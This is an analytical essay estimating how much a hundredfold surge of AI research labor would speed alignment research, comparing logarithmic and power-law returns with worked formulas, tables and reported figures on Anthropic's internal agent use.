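# Returns to alignment research when AI multiplies the labor a hundredfold

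## What a hundredfold surge in alignment research means

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. For example, a researcher might test whether a training method stops a model from deceiving its users, or build tools for reading the computations inside the model. Until recently humans did nearly all of this work, but AI systems now do a growing part of it inside the companies that build them. Training a new human researcher takes years, while a company with one capable research agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) can run thousands of copies as soon as it has the chips.

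If AI systems come to supply a hundred times the labor that now goes into alignment research, safety might advance a hundred times as fast, ten times as fast, or by a few fixed steps, depending on how progress responds to effort. A company that expects a hundredfold speedup can reasonably leave most of the problem to its future AI systems. But if the surge would produce only a few fixed steps, the company needs to know how many steps safety requires.

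### Measuring effort

A field's *effort flow* is the research labor it uses per year, and its *effort stock* is all the labor it has used so far. For example, a hypothetical field with 1,000 full-time researchers and an effort stock of 5,000 researcher-years has an effort flow of 1,000 researcher-years per year. The *surge factor*, m, multiplies the flow, so a surge with m = 100 raises this field's flow to 100,000 researcher-years per year.

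The surge raises the flow a hundredfold at once, but the stock grows more slowly. After one year the stock has gone from 5,000 to 105,000, a factor of 21, and it takes almost five years to reach a factor of 100. "A hundred times the effort" is therefore ambiguous, and anyone making a claim about returns has to specify whether they mean the flow or the stock.

Counting in *doublings* often helps. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, because 2 to the power of 6.6 is roughly 100. Going from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 is one doubling, and so is going from 50,000 to 100,000, although the second takes fifty times as many extra people.

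*Elasticity* (ε) is the percentage by which progress speeds up when effort rises by one percent. If ε is the same at every scale, multiplying effort by m multiplies the rate of progress by m^ε. A hundredfold surge therefore multiplies the rate by 100 when ε is 1, by 10 when ε is 0.5, and by about 3 when ε is 0.25.

The last term is *effective research labor*, which measures labor by the useful research it yields, in units of one human researcher. If 1,000 copies of an agent together yield as much useful research as 80 people would, they count as 80. The formula uses this quantity. Suppose a laboratory adds 100,000 copies to the invented field, and ten copies are worth one person. The field then has the equivalent of 11,000 researchers, so m is 11. Counting each copy as a person would give 101.

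Most of the differences between the answers come from three forms of returns. Under *logarithmic returns*, each doubling of effort adds the same amount of progress, so a hundredfold increase adds about 6.6 equal steps. Under *power-law returns*, the constant-elasticity case just described, each doubling multiplies progress by the same factor. Under *threshold returns*, extra effort brings no benefit until total effort reaches the amount the problem requires, when the whole benefit arrives at once.

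### Why people expect a surge

The plan goes back to March 2022, when Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, that humans need not solve the whole problem themselves. They could aim for a "minimum viable product", which is what software companies call the simplest version of a product that does its job. Here it would be an AI system just aligned and capable enough to do alignment research. Humans would then use it to work out how to align more capable systems.

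Leike's reasons were mostly about labor. His team had more promising ideas than people to pursue them, so he thought talent was the main bottleneck. Machines can work faster than people and try more things in parallel. He also thought recognizing a good alignment idea is often easier than inventing one, so even a mediocre generator of ideas might be useful if it produced enough of them. A laboratory could then make progress on alignment by spending money on computing power. Leike also saw the main drawback, which is that a system able to do alignment research would be very similar to one able to speed up AI development in general, and might do more to speed up AI development than to advance alignment.

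In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to pursue this idea. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, described the team's goal as solving alignment for superintelligent AI (AI well beyond human ability) within four years. The team planned to first build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human level and then hand it the rest of the problem. That schedule would have ended in mid-2027.

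Joe Carlsmith makes the fullest case for the approach in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He starts from two feedback loops, one in which better AI helps build still better AI and another in which it helps people handle AI safely. If the first loop runs on fast, plentiful AI labor while the second depends on slow, scarce human labor, humans will probably run out of time unless the problem needs little work or everyone agrees to slow down. He doubts that anyone can count on a long slowdown, which leaves AI labor as the way to keep safety work moving.

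Carlsmith then argues that building an AI alignment researcher first does not make aligning a superintelligence any less feasible, because building a system that safely does alignment research at the level of the best human experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If humans could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the researcher, and would have its help from then on. The argument seems sound, but it addresses whether this approach can work, not how long it would take. That depends on how much a hundredfold increase in expert labor speeds up the research.

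His own list of failures includes the possibility that no amount of research at the level of top human experts would be enough, even with somewhat more capable systems built along the way. It also includes the possibility that some amount would be enough, but the laboratory does too little of it for lack of time, computing power or staff. He also allows that the problems may be easy enough for a small amount of human labor to solve. The surge would be insufficient in the first case and unnecessary in the last, so the argument for automating alignment research is strongest between them, where the required labor exceeds what humans can supply in time but not what AI systems can.

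He also expects automation to be easiest in research where a single number can show improvement, and still fairly promising in ordinary empirical science, where people can check a result against an experiment. He is more worried about conceptual questions, which people can judge only by thinking about them. If he is right, a surge might increase effective labor a hundredfold in experimental work but far less in conceptual work, which may matter just as much.

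### How much AI labor the laboratories already use

When Leike made his proposal, AI systems could not do research of this kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) shows how quickly that changed, using scores from CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is a much smaller achievement than coming up with a good idea for one, but in 2026 researchers also published the first studies of agents that propose, run and analyze alignment experiments by themselves.

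Anthropic has disclosed the most about its own use of agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). In the same disclosure, Anthropic rated its AI model, Claude, as "leading" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic did not find full autonomy in any area it measured.

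Only a fraction of those 30,000 agents work on safety. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for research that AI systems drove themselves. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Anthropic regards these shares as conservative because it counted computing power as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. If agents are divided in the same proportions as computing power, 12% of the 30,000, or about 3,600, work on safety at any moment. "Safety" is also a broader category than alignment, since it can include work such as preventing misuse.

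The size of the human field is less certain, because the total depends on whether one counts only people who work on alignment full time or also engineers who spend part of their week on it. The invented field's 1,000 researchers are a convenient assumption for the first group, not an actual count. On that assumption, Anthropic's safety agents already outnumber the world's full-time alignment researchers by between three and four to one. With 500 researchers the ratio would be about seven to one, and with 2,000 about two to one. If each agent did the work of one human researcher, m would be 4.6 from this one company's agents alone, and a hundredfold surge would take 99,000 agents, about 27 times as many as Anthropic has.

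Usage has been growing very fast. The value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, measured at the prices it charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026). That is about one doubling a month. At that pace, a factor of 27 would take less than five months, but the pace is unlikely to last because the supply of chips and electricity doesn't double every month. The growth also started from a low base, and the figure covers the whole company, including sales staff.

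### Why copies are not yet labor

None of these counts measures effective research labor, though hours are a slightly better guide than copies. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The ratio was 19 to 1 in the company's research organizations, according to a Financial Express report on the same study, *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (2026).

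But Claude spends around 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a human to respond, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (2026). If the 19 hours include that waiting, Claude works for fewer than four of them. People also have to read the output. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents produce, and conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

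Progress also doesn't rise in proportion to labor. The best evidence so far concerns AI capabilities rather than alignment. It comes from an eleven-week investigation by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of model capability have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. Over roughly the same period, staff who used the most capable internal model came to rate themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

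Taken at face value, a factor of 12 in labor and a factor of 1.9 in progress imply an elasticity of about 0.26. That is probably too low, because the 12 describes users of the newest model late in the period, whereas the 1.9 is an average over the whole period, and people may well overestimate their own productivity. However, some of the speed-up did not come from AI, which biases the estimate upward. Outsiders can do little to narrow the estimate, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

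Informed people also disagree about how much extra labor speeds up progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, responds to Anthropic's account of an earlier model. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing, which Redwood interprets as staff working about 40 times as fast. Redwood itself guesses that about 5 times would be enough. The first figure implies an elasticity of 0.19 and the second 0.43. If elasticity stays constant up to a hundredfold increase in labor, which is a bold assumption, progress would be 2.4 times as fast under the first estimate and 7.3 times as fast under the second. Both estimates are for people working faster. Extra copies working in parallel would probably speed up progress less, since they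 would partly duplicate one another's work.

Alignment may respond to labor better or worse than capabilities do. It has no agreed index on which to measure a factor of 1.9, and Carlsmith expects its conceptual part to be the hardest to automate. The same agents also speed up the development of the systems that need aligning. OpenAI, which intends to build an automated researcher, has written that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace." If AI labor at Anthropic grew a hundredfold and the company divided its computing power as it did in that July week, safety would get a hundred times as much AI labor as it does now, but so would the work that received the other 94% of the computing power.

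## Logarithmic returns

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for a law of logarithmic returns in two posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expects it to hold in any field with many dissimilar problems, but only "over a reasonable range" of effort. A hundredfold increase in labor may well go beyond that range.

### Deriving the law from a list of problems

Cotton-Barratt models a field as a list of separate problems, each with a difficulty (the work it takes to solve) and a benefit (what the solution is worth). He assumes that the difficulties range over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with about the same number of problems in each, and that benefit is unrelated to difficulty.

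Suppose a field has ten problems that take one researcher-year each, ten that take ten years and ten that take a hundred. Researchers who start with the easiest finish the first group after 10 researcher-years, the second after 110 and the third after 1,110. Each group takes ten times as much work as the one before but brings the same benefit, so total effort has to grow roughly tenfold for every ten further solutions.

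To write this as a formula, let d be the difficulty of the easiest problem and k the number of problems within each factor of e (about 2.7) in difficulty. If researchers take the easiest problems first, R units of total effort solve about

N = k × ln(1 + R/(kd))

problems. Once R is much larger than kd, the 1 hardly matters, and each doubling of effort solves about 0.69k more problems. When R is much smaller than kd, N is close to R/d, so doubling the effort doubles the number of solutions. A very young field therefore does better than the logarithm, because its researchers still have plenty of easy problems to choose from.

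The derivation assumes that researchers know which problems are easiest, but Cotton-Barratt also considers cases where they know more or less. If they knew every problem's difficulty and benefit, they would start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of effort. As long as benefits vary much less than difficulties, that ratio also ranges over several orders of magnitude, and the same argument produces a logarithm over a slightly different range. If they knew nothing, they would split their effort equally among all the problems. They would still solve the easiest first, but returns would diminish a little more slowly, since each solution frees effort for the remaining problems. Real researchers have partial knowledge, so he expects their results to fall between these two cases.

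For alignment, the assumption about benefits is the most doubtful. The hardest problems, such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, may also matter most. In that case returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically, and if a problem ten times as hard is worth ten times as much, they don't diminish at all. Cotton-Barratt also excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the next, and suggests treating each such field as a single problem of unknown difficulty.

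Logarithmic returns depend just as much on the even spread of difficulties. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models an AI system that generates candidate discoveries, keeps those that pass a check and trains on the results. In one version, the chance that an attempt produces the k-th easiest discovery is proportional to 1/k^α, with α above 1. The number of attempts needed to make D different discoveries then grows as D^α. With α = 2, a hundred times as many attempts yield ten times as many discoveries, so returns follow a power law rather than a logarithm.

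Returns are no longer logarithmic because the difficulties are not evenly spread across orders of magnitude. With α = 2, ten discoveries are at most a hundred times as hard to hit as the easiest one, and another 90 are between a hundred and ten thousand times as hard. Each hundredfold range of difficulty contains more discoveries than the last, so each hundredfold increase in effort yields more new ones. If the chance of hitting a discovery instead fell by a fixed percentage from each one to the next, the same sampling process would give logarithmic returns. Nobody has a list of alignment problems with their difficulties, so we can't check which pattern they follow.

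The law also does not determine how much each step achieves. Cotton-Barratt uses it to explain experience curves, the tendency of manufacturing costs to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles. He assumes that production brings learning, that learning has logarithmic returns and that separate improvements multiply, so two improvements that each halve the cost would together cut it to a quarter. If steps in alignment worked this way and each one halved the chance of a serious failure, the 6.6 steps from a hundredfold increase in effort would reduce that chance to 1% of its starting value. If each step cut the chance by a tenth, about half of it would remain. Returns are logarithmic in both cases if progress is measured in steps, but the two cases would justify very different levels of confidence in a surge.

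### Deriving it from steady progress

Cotton-Barratt learned only after making his prediction that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had proposed the same law in a 1978 book, *Scientific Progress*. Rescher had reasoned in the opposite direction, starting from the observation that scientists make first-rate discoveries at a steady rate although the resources they use grow exponentially. If resources double every fifteen years and each fifteen-year period brings the same number of major discoveries, then each doubling yields the same number. New drugs in the United States seem to follow the same pattern. Approvals have risen roughly linearly while resources grew exponentially, though Cotton-Barratt notes that the shortage of easy discoveries may not be the only reason.

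Rescher (1996) explained the pattern by the cost of instruments. *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* argues that scientists eventually make the main discoveries available with a given generation of telescopes or particle accelerators, and that further ones require the next generation, which costs far more. Rescher thought nature would probably never run out of new phenomena, but that they would become more expensive to reach.

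Cotton-Barratt thinks this mechanism applies only in fairly restricted domains. Alignment may partly be such a domain, because some failures may appear only in models more capable than any that exist today. Extra researchers could study current models more thoroughly, but they could not observe those failures until someone built those models.

Rescher's inference has a gap, however. Progress would also look steady if it depended mainly on time, for instance because researchers had to test each discovery for years before building on it. The growing number of scientists would then have contributed little. Exponentially growing inputs and steady outputs fit both explanations, but a hundredfold increase in effort would bring 6.6 steps if returns are logarithmic and almost nothing if progress depends mainly on time.

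It is hard to establish that output is steady. In the largest test, *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020, measuring knowledge with an index of how much structure citations add to the literature. The index rose almost linearly while the number of papers grew exponentially. It also rose linearly for 7.6 million patents. A separate check, which did not use the index, covered 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in how long the proofs took.

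But part of this result may come from the index. Kang and colleagues calculate it as the difference between two entropies, which are measures of information. The entropy of a distribution over n papers can't exceed the logarithm of n, which grows only linearly when n grows exponentially. An index built this way would be unlikely to show exponential growth in knowledge even if that had occurred. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is new and not yet widely accepted.

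Xiangyi Meng, a physicist who did not take part in the study, called the linear result surprising in Physics World's *Knowledge grows step-by-step despite the exponential growth of papers, finds study* (2024). He thought the relationship was more likely to be a polynomial close to a straight line. He also thought research funding might be a better measure of input than papers, which vary greatly in quality.

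The estimated returns also depend on how the growth in papers is described. *Exploring the Disproportion Between Scientific Productivity and Knowledge Amount* (2021) applied the same index to the years 1970 to 2020 and also found almost linear growth in knowledge, but described the growth in papers as polynomial. If papers grow as the square of time and knowledge grows in proportion to time, knowledge grows as the square root of papers, so a hundredfold increase in papers would multiply knowledge by ten. Exponential and polynomial growth in papers can look much alike over fifty years, but when knowledge grows linearly, exponential growth implies logarithmic returns and polynomial growth implies a power law.

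Rescher's law has some support from a measure that does not rely on entropy. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, counted first-rate contributors to nineteenth-century mathematics and physics and found logarithmic returns except in the early phases. Even where returns were logarithmic, the gain from a given proportional increase in researchers fluctuated strongly over time. Kang and colleagues also found that fields switched from one linear rate to another, often around major breakthroughs. So even if the law is right on average, the past gain from a given proportional increase in researchers may be a poor guide to the gain during a surge.

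### Where the range ends

Cotton-Barratt gives an example that shows how a surge can exhaust a field. There are 100 problems of equal benefit. The easiest takes one unit of effort, and each of the others takes 1.05 times as much as the one before, so the hardest takes about 125. Together they take about 2,610 units. (He gives 2,484, which is the total for the first 99.)

If researchers solve the easiest problems first, 200 units of effort solve 49 problems. Each further doubling of effort should add about 14, so a hundredfold increase should bring the total to about 143, but there are only 100 problems. Researchers solve the last one after 2,610 units, when effort has risen only thirteenfold. The other 17,390 units, or 87% of the total effort, solve no more problems.

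Suppose the list continues to 200 problems, each still 1.05 times as hard as the one before. The same 20,000 units solve 141, very close to the logarithmic prediction. The remaining 59 would take another 326,000 units.

| Total effort | Logarithmic prediction | Solved, list of 100 | Solved, list of 200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2,000 | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| 20,000 | 143 | 100 | 141 |

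The two fields progress identically until effort has risen thirteenfold. An observer who stopped at 200 units, or even 2,000, could not have told from either field's progress how long its list was. A good logarithmic fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that the law will still hold after a hundredfold increase.

The results are different if researchers can't tell which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt finds that when effort is spread equally over all 100 problems, 200 units solve only 16, 1,000 solve 58 and 2,000 solve 81. If returns were exactly logarithmic, the value of an extra unit would fall by a factor of 2 between 1,000 and 2,000 units. It falls by a factor of only 1.4 with 100 problems, and by 1.9 with 200.

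Extending his 200-problem version to 20,000 units gives 106 solutions, against 141 for researchers who take the easiest problems first. Most of the effort goes into problems that are still unfinished at that point. The first 200 units are even less productive, because each problem gets one unit and only the easiest is solved. Judging difficulty well matters a great deal in this model, since researchers who knew the order of difficulty would need only about 3,500 units to solve the same 106 problems.

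Cotton-Barratt doubts that this slower decline matters much in practice, because it comes from concentrating effort on fewer and fewer problems, while work in a real field often raises more questions than it settles. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, Rescher went further and held that each answer creates at least one new question, so science never runs out of questions.

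Alignment research, unlike science as a whole, has a practical goal. Researchers need to answer only enough questions about AI systems to make the systems safe, and those questions may be few. If a surge in AI labor answered them all, idle labor would be good news. It would be less good if AI agents had run out only of the problems they could work on, and people still had to solve the conceptual ones.

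Errors can also become a problem before the list runs out. Avestimehr and colleagues show that as genuine discoveries become rarer, even a low rate of mistaken acceptances can let in false results faster than true ones. In the 200-problem example, the next problem takes about 11 units of effort after the first 200 units, but about 970 after 20,000. Suppose one unit in a thousand produces a false result that passes review. The field then accepts about one false result for every 90 true ones near the start of the surge, and roughly one for each true one by the end. Checking that works well in a small field may therefore be inadequate after a surge, even if the reviewers are just as careful.

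### Converting a surge into years of progress

In these examples, effort means the accumulated stock, whereas a surge multiplies the yearly flow. The law fits Rescher's steady rate of discovery only if it applies to the stock. If yearly discoveries rose with the logarithm of the flow, exponential growth in researchers would make discoveries come faster every year.

Cotton-Barratt suggests using a field's past growth to quantify the law. Suppose total investment in medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by 6 months a decade. Each 3% increase in total investment then adds about 0.6 months to healthy life expectancy. We can use the same reasoning to convert a surge of research into years of ordinary progress, where one year is the progress the field would make in a year if it kept growing as before.

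Let the flow be F and its past growth rate g. If growth has been exponential for a long time, the stock is F/g. With g at 25%, for example, the field has used four times its current yearly labor. An ordinary year raises the logarithm of the stock by g. A surge that holds the flow at mF for t years adds mFt to the stock, which multiplies it by 1 + mgt. Dividing the logarithm of that factor by g gives

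years of ordinary progress = ln(1 + mgt)/g.

With g = 25%, one year at m = 100 multiplies the stock by 26 and produces about 13 years of ordinary progress. One year at m = 1,000 produces about 22. The hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers with a stock of 5,000 researcher-years has a growth rate of 20%, so a year at m = 100 would produce about 15 years of ordinary progress. The next table shows the results of a one-year surge at other growth rates.

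| Past growth rate (g) | m = 10 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 7 years | 24 years | 46 years |
| 25% | 5 years | 13 years | 22 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |

A year at a hundred times the usual flow gives a slowly growing field more years' worth of ordinary progress than a fast-growing one, but each of those years is worth less. At 10% annual growth, the surge multiplies the stock by 11, or about 3.5 doublings. At 50%, it multiplies the stock by 51, or about 5.7 doublings. The faster-growing field gains more doublings, but it was already doubling more quickly, so the surge puts it fewer years ahead. In the medical example, the surge would bring about 46 years of ordinary progress, or only 28 months of healthy life.

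Most of the gain comes early. With g = 25% and m = 100, progress starts at a hundred times the ordinary rate, and the first month brings about four and a half years of ordinary progress. By the end of the first year, the rate has fallen to about four times the ordinary rate. The second year adds less than three years of progress, and after almost four years the field is back to its ordinary pace while still using a hundred times the labor it had before the surge. A laboratory that extrapolated from the first month would badly overestimate progress over the rest of the year.

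These early figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The formula assumes that a hundred times the labor can do a hundred times the work at once, with no step waiting for an earlier one. Four and a half years of progress in a month is hard to believe in a field where some experiments take longer than a month to run. The formula also assumes steady exponential growth in the past, constant flow during the surge, and enough problems to stay within the logarithmic range, and m must measure effective research labor rather than the number of AI copies.

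If the assumptions hold, the labor multiplier m rises steeply with the amount of progress needed. At 25% growth, getting 20 years of ordinary progress in one year takes m = 590, and getting 30 years takes about 7,200. A laboratory confident that alignment needs only ten more years at the ordinary pace could plan around a hundredfold surge. If alignment needs thirty, the laboratory would do better to look for more calendar time, since even a thousandfold surge lasting a year would leave it short by about eight years of ordinary progress.

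## Power-law returns and how they differ from logarithmic ones

Economists who study long-run growth usually assume that research follows a power law. If A is the level of knowledge in a field and S is the number of researchers working in it, knowledge grows at the rate

Ȧ/A = α × S^λ × A^(−β).

Ȧ is the amount A gains per year, so the left side is a percentage growth rate. The constant α sets the scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this equation to estimate how far AI labor could speed up technological progress as a whole. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies an equivalent equation to research on AI itself, replacing S with the combined effort of people and AI systems.

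For a whole economy, A is productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital. For alignment, suppose A is the number of tasks AI systems complete per serious failure. S is then the field's research effort per unit of time, measured in effective researchers rather than AI copies.

### Crowding and difficulty

The *crowding exponent*, λ, measures how much the pace of progress rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, the pace less than doubles because they partly duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". λ is the elasticity of the pace with respect to S, so a hundredfold increase in S immediately multiplies the pace by 100^λ, or about 32 when λ is 0.75.

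λ may depend on how quickly the extra researchers arrive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, expect duplication and a shortage of talent to matter more if a field doubles within a year than if it grows gradually. A surge in AI labor would be very sudden. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, while full automation could enlarge the workforce for AI research by the same factor in months or years.

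However, AI copies do not become less able as their number grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent crowding among human researchers to a decline in average ability as more people enter research. Without that decline, λ would be closer to 1 for AI labor, unless copies of the same model think so alike that they duplicate one another's work more than people do.

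The *difficulty exponent*, β, describes how quickly research gets harder as a field advances. Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, and economists call the result "fishing out". For example, Bloom and colleagues estimate that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers produces the same percentage growth forever. If β is 2 and λ is 1, the field needs four times as many researchers to keep up its growth rate once A has doubled.

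### How the gain wears off

A surge raises S at once, but as A rises, β starts to slow the field down. If S stays constant at its new level, the equation has an exact solution. Multiplying both sides by A^β gives A^(β−1) × Ȧ = αS^λ, and the left side is the yearly increase in A^β divided by β. A^β therefore rises by the same amount every year:

A(t)^β = A₀^β + αβS^λ × t.

In a hypothetical field where A was growing by 10% a year before the surge, a hundredfold surge with λ = 1 raises the growth rate to 1,000% a year. If research never got harder, A would be about 22,000 times as high after one year of continuous growth at that rate. The table shows how much smaller the gain is when research does get harder.

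| β | A after one year | Growth rate after one year, compared with before the surge | Time until growth is back to 10% | A at that time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 11 times | 9.1 times | 9.9 years | 100 times |
| 2 | 4.6 times | 4.8 times | 5.0 years | 10 times |
| 3 | 3.1 times | 3.2 times | 3.3 years | 4.6 times |

A bigger surge would last about as long. With β = 2, a thousandfold surge also wears off after about five years, although by then A is 32 times as high instead of ten. In general, A has risen by a factor of m^(λ/β) by the time growth returns to its old rate, so the ratio λ/β determines how much a permanent increase in labor eventually achieves.

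The same ratio determines whether AI research can speed itself up. Better AI software lets a company run more or better AI researchers, so S rises along with A. If S rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress accelerates when λ/β is above 1. Chan and colleagues call this ratio the returns to research effort. Alignment research has no comparable loop. A better way to detect deception adds researchers only to the extent that a company then trusts its AI systems with more work. Alignment research could therefore slow down as easy discoveries run out, even while capability research is still accelerating.

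To sustain faster progress, a field has to keep adding labor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates the research effort needed for technology to advance ten times as fast for a decade, using λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Effort would first have to jump by a factor of 21.5, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It would then have to grow by 40% a year instead of the usual 4%, ending the decade at about 620 times its starting level. If effort could rise only a hundredfold in total, the tenfold pace would last between four and five years. In a field whose effort had been growing at 25% a year, it would last only about seven months, because difficulty was already rising faster.

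### One curve, two labels

The solution also shows that this power law becomes logarithmic if we count progress in doublings of A. With λ = 1, A^β rises in proportion to the labor that researchers add, so in a field with a long history, A is roughly proportional to the effort stock raised to the power 1/β. If β is 2, a hundredfold increase in the stock multiplies A by ten, which is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling of the stock adds half a doubling of A.

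The two earlier examples are both power laws when measured by the number of tasks per failure. In the first, each doubling of effort halved the chance of a serious failure, so β is 1. In the second, each doubling cut the chance by a tenth, so β is about 6.6.

The number of years of ordinary progress also turns out to be the same under either label. Suppose a field's labor has grown at a steady rate g and A has grown steadily too. The two growth rates are then linked, because β times the growth rate of A must equal λg. A surge that lasts t years produces

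years of ordinary progress = ln(1 + λg × m^λ × t)/(λg).

With λ = 1, this is the formula for logarithmic returns. β drops out because a field with a high β also makes slow progress in ordinary years. The crowding exponent still matters, as the table shows for a hundredfold surge with g at 25%.

| λ | Pace at the start | Progress in the first month | Progress in the first year | Pace after one year |
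|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 times ordinary | 4.5 years | 13 years | 3.8 times ordinary |
| 0.75 | 32 times ordinary | 2.1 years | 10 years | 4.6 times ordinary |
| 0.5 | 10 times ordinary | 0.8 years | 6.5 years | 4.4 times ordinary |

Crowding slows progress a lot in the first month but much less over the year as a whole. A crowded field starts more slowly, which leaves it more easy discoveries to make later, and by the end of the year it is moving slightly faster than an uncrowded one.

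### Which unit suits safety

Bloom and colleagues choose their unit so that a constant flow of new ideas produces constant percentage growth. They call this "just a convenient definition" and suggest a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* agreed that research gets harder by that standard, but asked why it should be the benchmark.

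Percentages are a natural unit for productivity, but the right unit for safety depends on what the failures do. If they are harmful but survivable, people will care about how many happen each year, which is the number of tasks that year divided by A. When AI use grows tenfold, A must also grow tenfold to keep that number constant. Doublings are then the convenient unit, because we can compare doublings of A directly with doublings of AI use.

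If a single failure would be catastrophic, however, the value of a surge that multiplies A by ten depends on how safe the systems were to begin with. Suppose AI systems will carry out 1,000 tasks in which such a failure could happen. If they fail once in 100 tasks on average, a catastrophe is almost certain. The chance falls to 63% at one failure in 1,000 tasks, about 10% at one in 10,000, and about 1% at one in 100,000. Each step is the same tenfold improvement in A, but the steps reduce the chance of catastrophe by 37, 54 and 9 percentage points.

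I would track research progress in doublings, but use the probability of catastrophe to decide whether there has been enough. The unit doesn't affect when a field reaches a given level of reliability. If a laboratory specifies the failure rate it needs, it can ask how much labor that takes without deciding whether to call the returns logarithmic.

### A difference that units cannot remove

When a surge begins, A is the same as it would have been without the surge, so the surge speeds up progress by the same factor whatever unit we use to measure progress. Whether the pace depends on a power of S or on its logarithm is therefore a question about research, and the answer doesn't depend on the unit.

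*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers both power-law and logarithmic returns. Its logarithmic variant, credited to Phil Trammell, replaces S^λ with the logarithm of S and leaves out β. The reasoning is that a growing workforce first takes on the tasks that are easiest to divide up. Eventually only experiments that must wait for earlier ones are left, and extra researchers have almost nothing useful to do.

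The paper sets the logarithmic version so that, at today's level of effort, a 1% increase in researchers raises the pace by 0.75%, as in a power law with λ = 0.75. Doubling the number of researchers then multiplies the pace by 1.5 in the logarithmic version and 1.7 in the power law, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data. But a hundredfold increase multiplies it by 4.5 in the logarithmic version and 32 in the power law. At ten million times today's effort, the increase the paper considers, the factors are 13 and about 180,000.

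A laboratory whose research sped up after it doubled its staff could not tell from this whether to expect power-law or logarithmic returns. The gap between the two exists from the first day of a surge in labor, so it is not caused by the field running out of easy discoveries.

### Searching for the best idea

The production function describes diminishing returns but doesn't explain them. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, proposed an explanation to account for why patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while the number of researchers employed in the United States grew sixfold. In his model, every new idea is a random draw from a fixed distribution of possible techniques, and people use only the best technique found so far. As that technique improves, a smaller share of new ideas beat it.

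*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), an earlier version, shows that the number of breakthroughs, meaning ideas better than all previous ones, does not depend on the distribution from which ideas are drawn. Each of the first hundred ideas is equally likely to be the best of them, so the hundredth is a breakthrough with probability 1/100. The expected number of breakthroughs after K draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, or about ln K + 0.58, which is 5.2 after 100 draws and 9.8 after 10,000.

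The distribution does determine how much each breakthrough improves on the last. This depends on its upper tail, meaning how common very good ideas are. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) proves a general rule that the best idea after K draws is roughly as good as the level that one draw in K exceeds.

For example, a laboratory might try out alignment methods and give each a score, with an average of 1. The scores might be spread evenly between 0 and an upper limit of 2. They might have a thin exponential tail, where each additional point makes a score rarer by the same factor. Or they might have a heavy tail, called a Pareto tail, where each doubling of the score makes it rarer by the same factor, which is four in the table.

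| Methods tried | Best score, upper limit of 2 | Best score, exponential tail | Best score, Pareto tail |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 9.8 | 88.6 |

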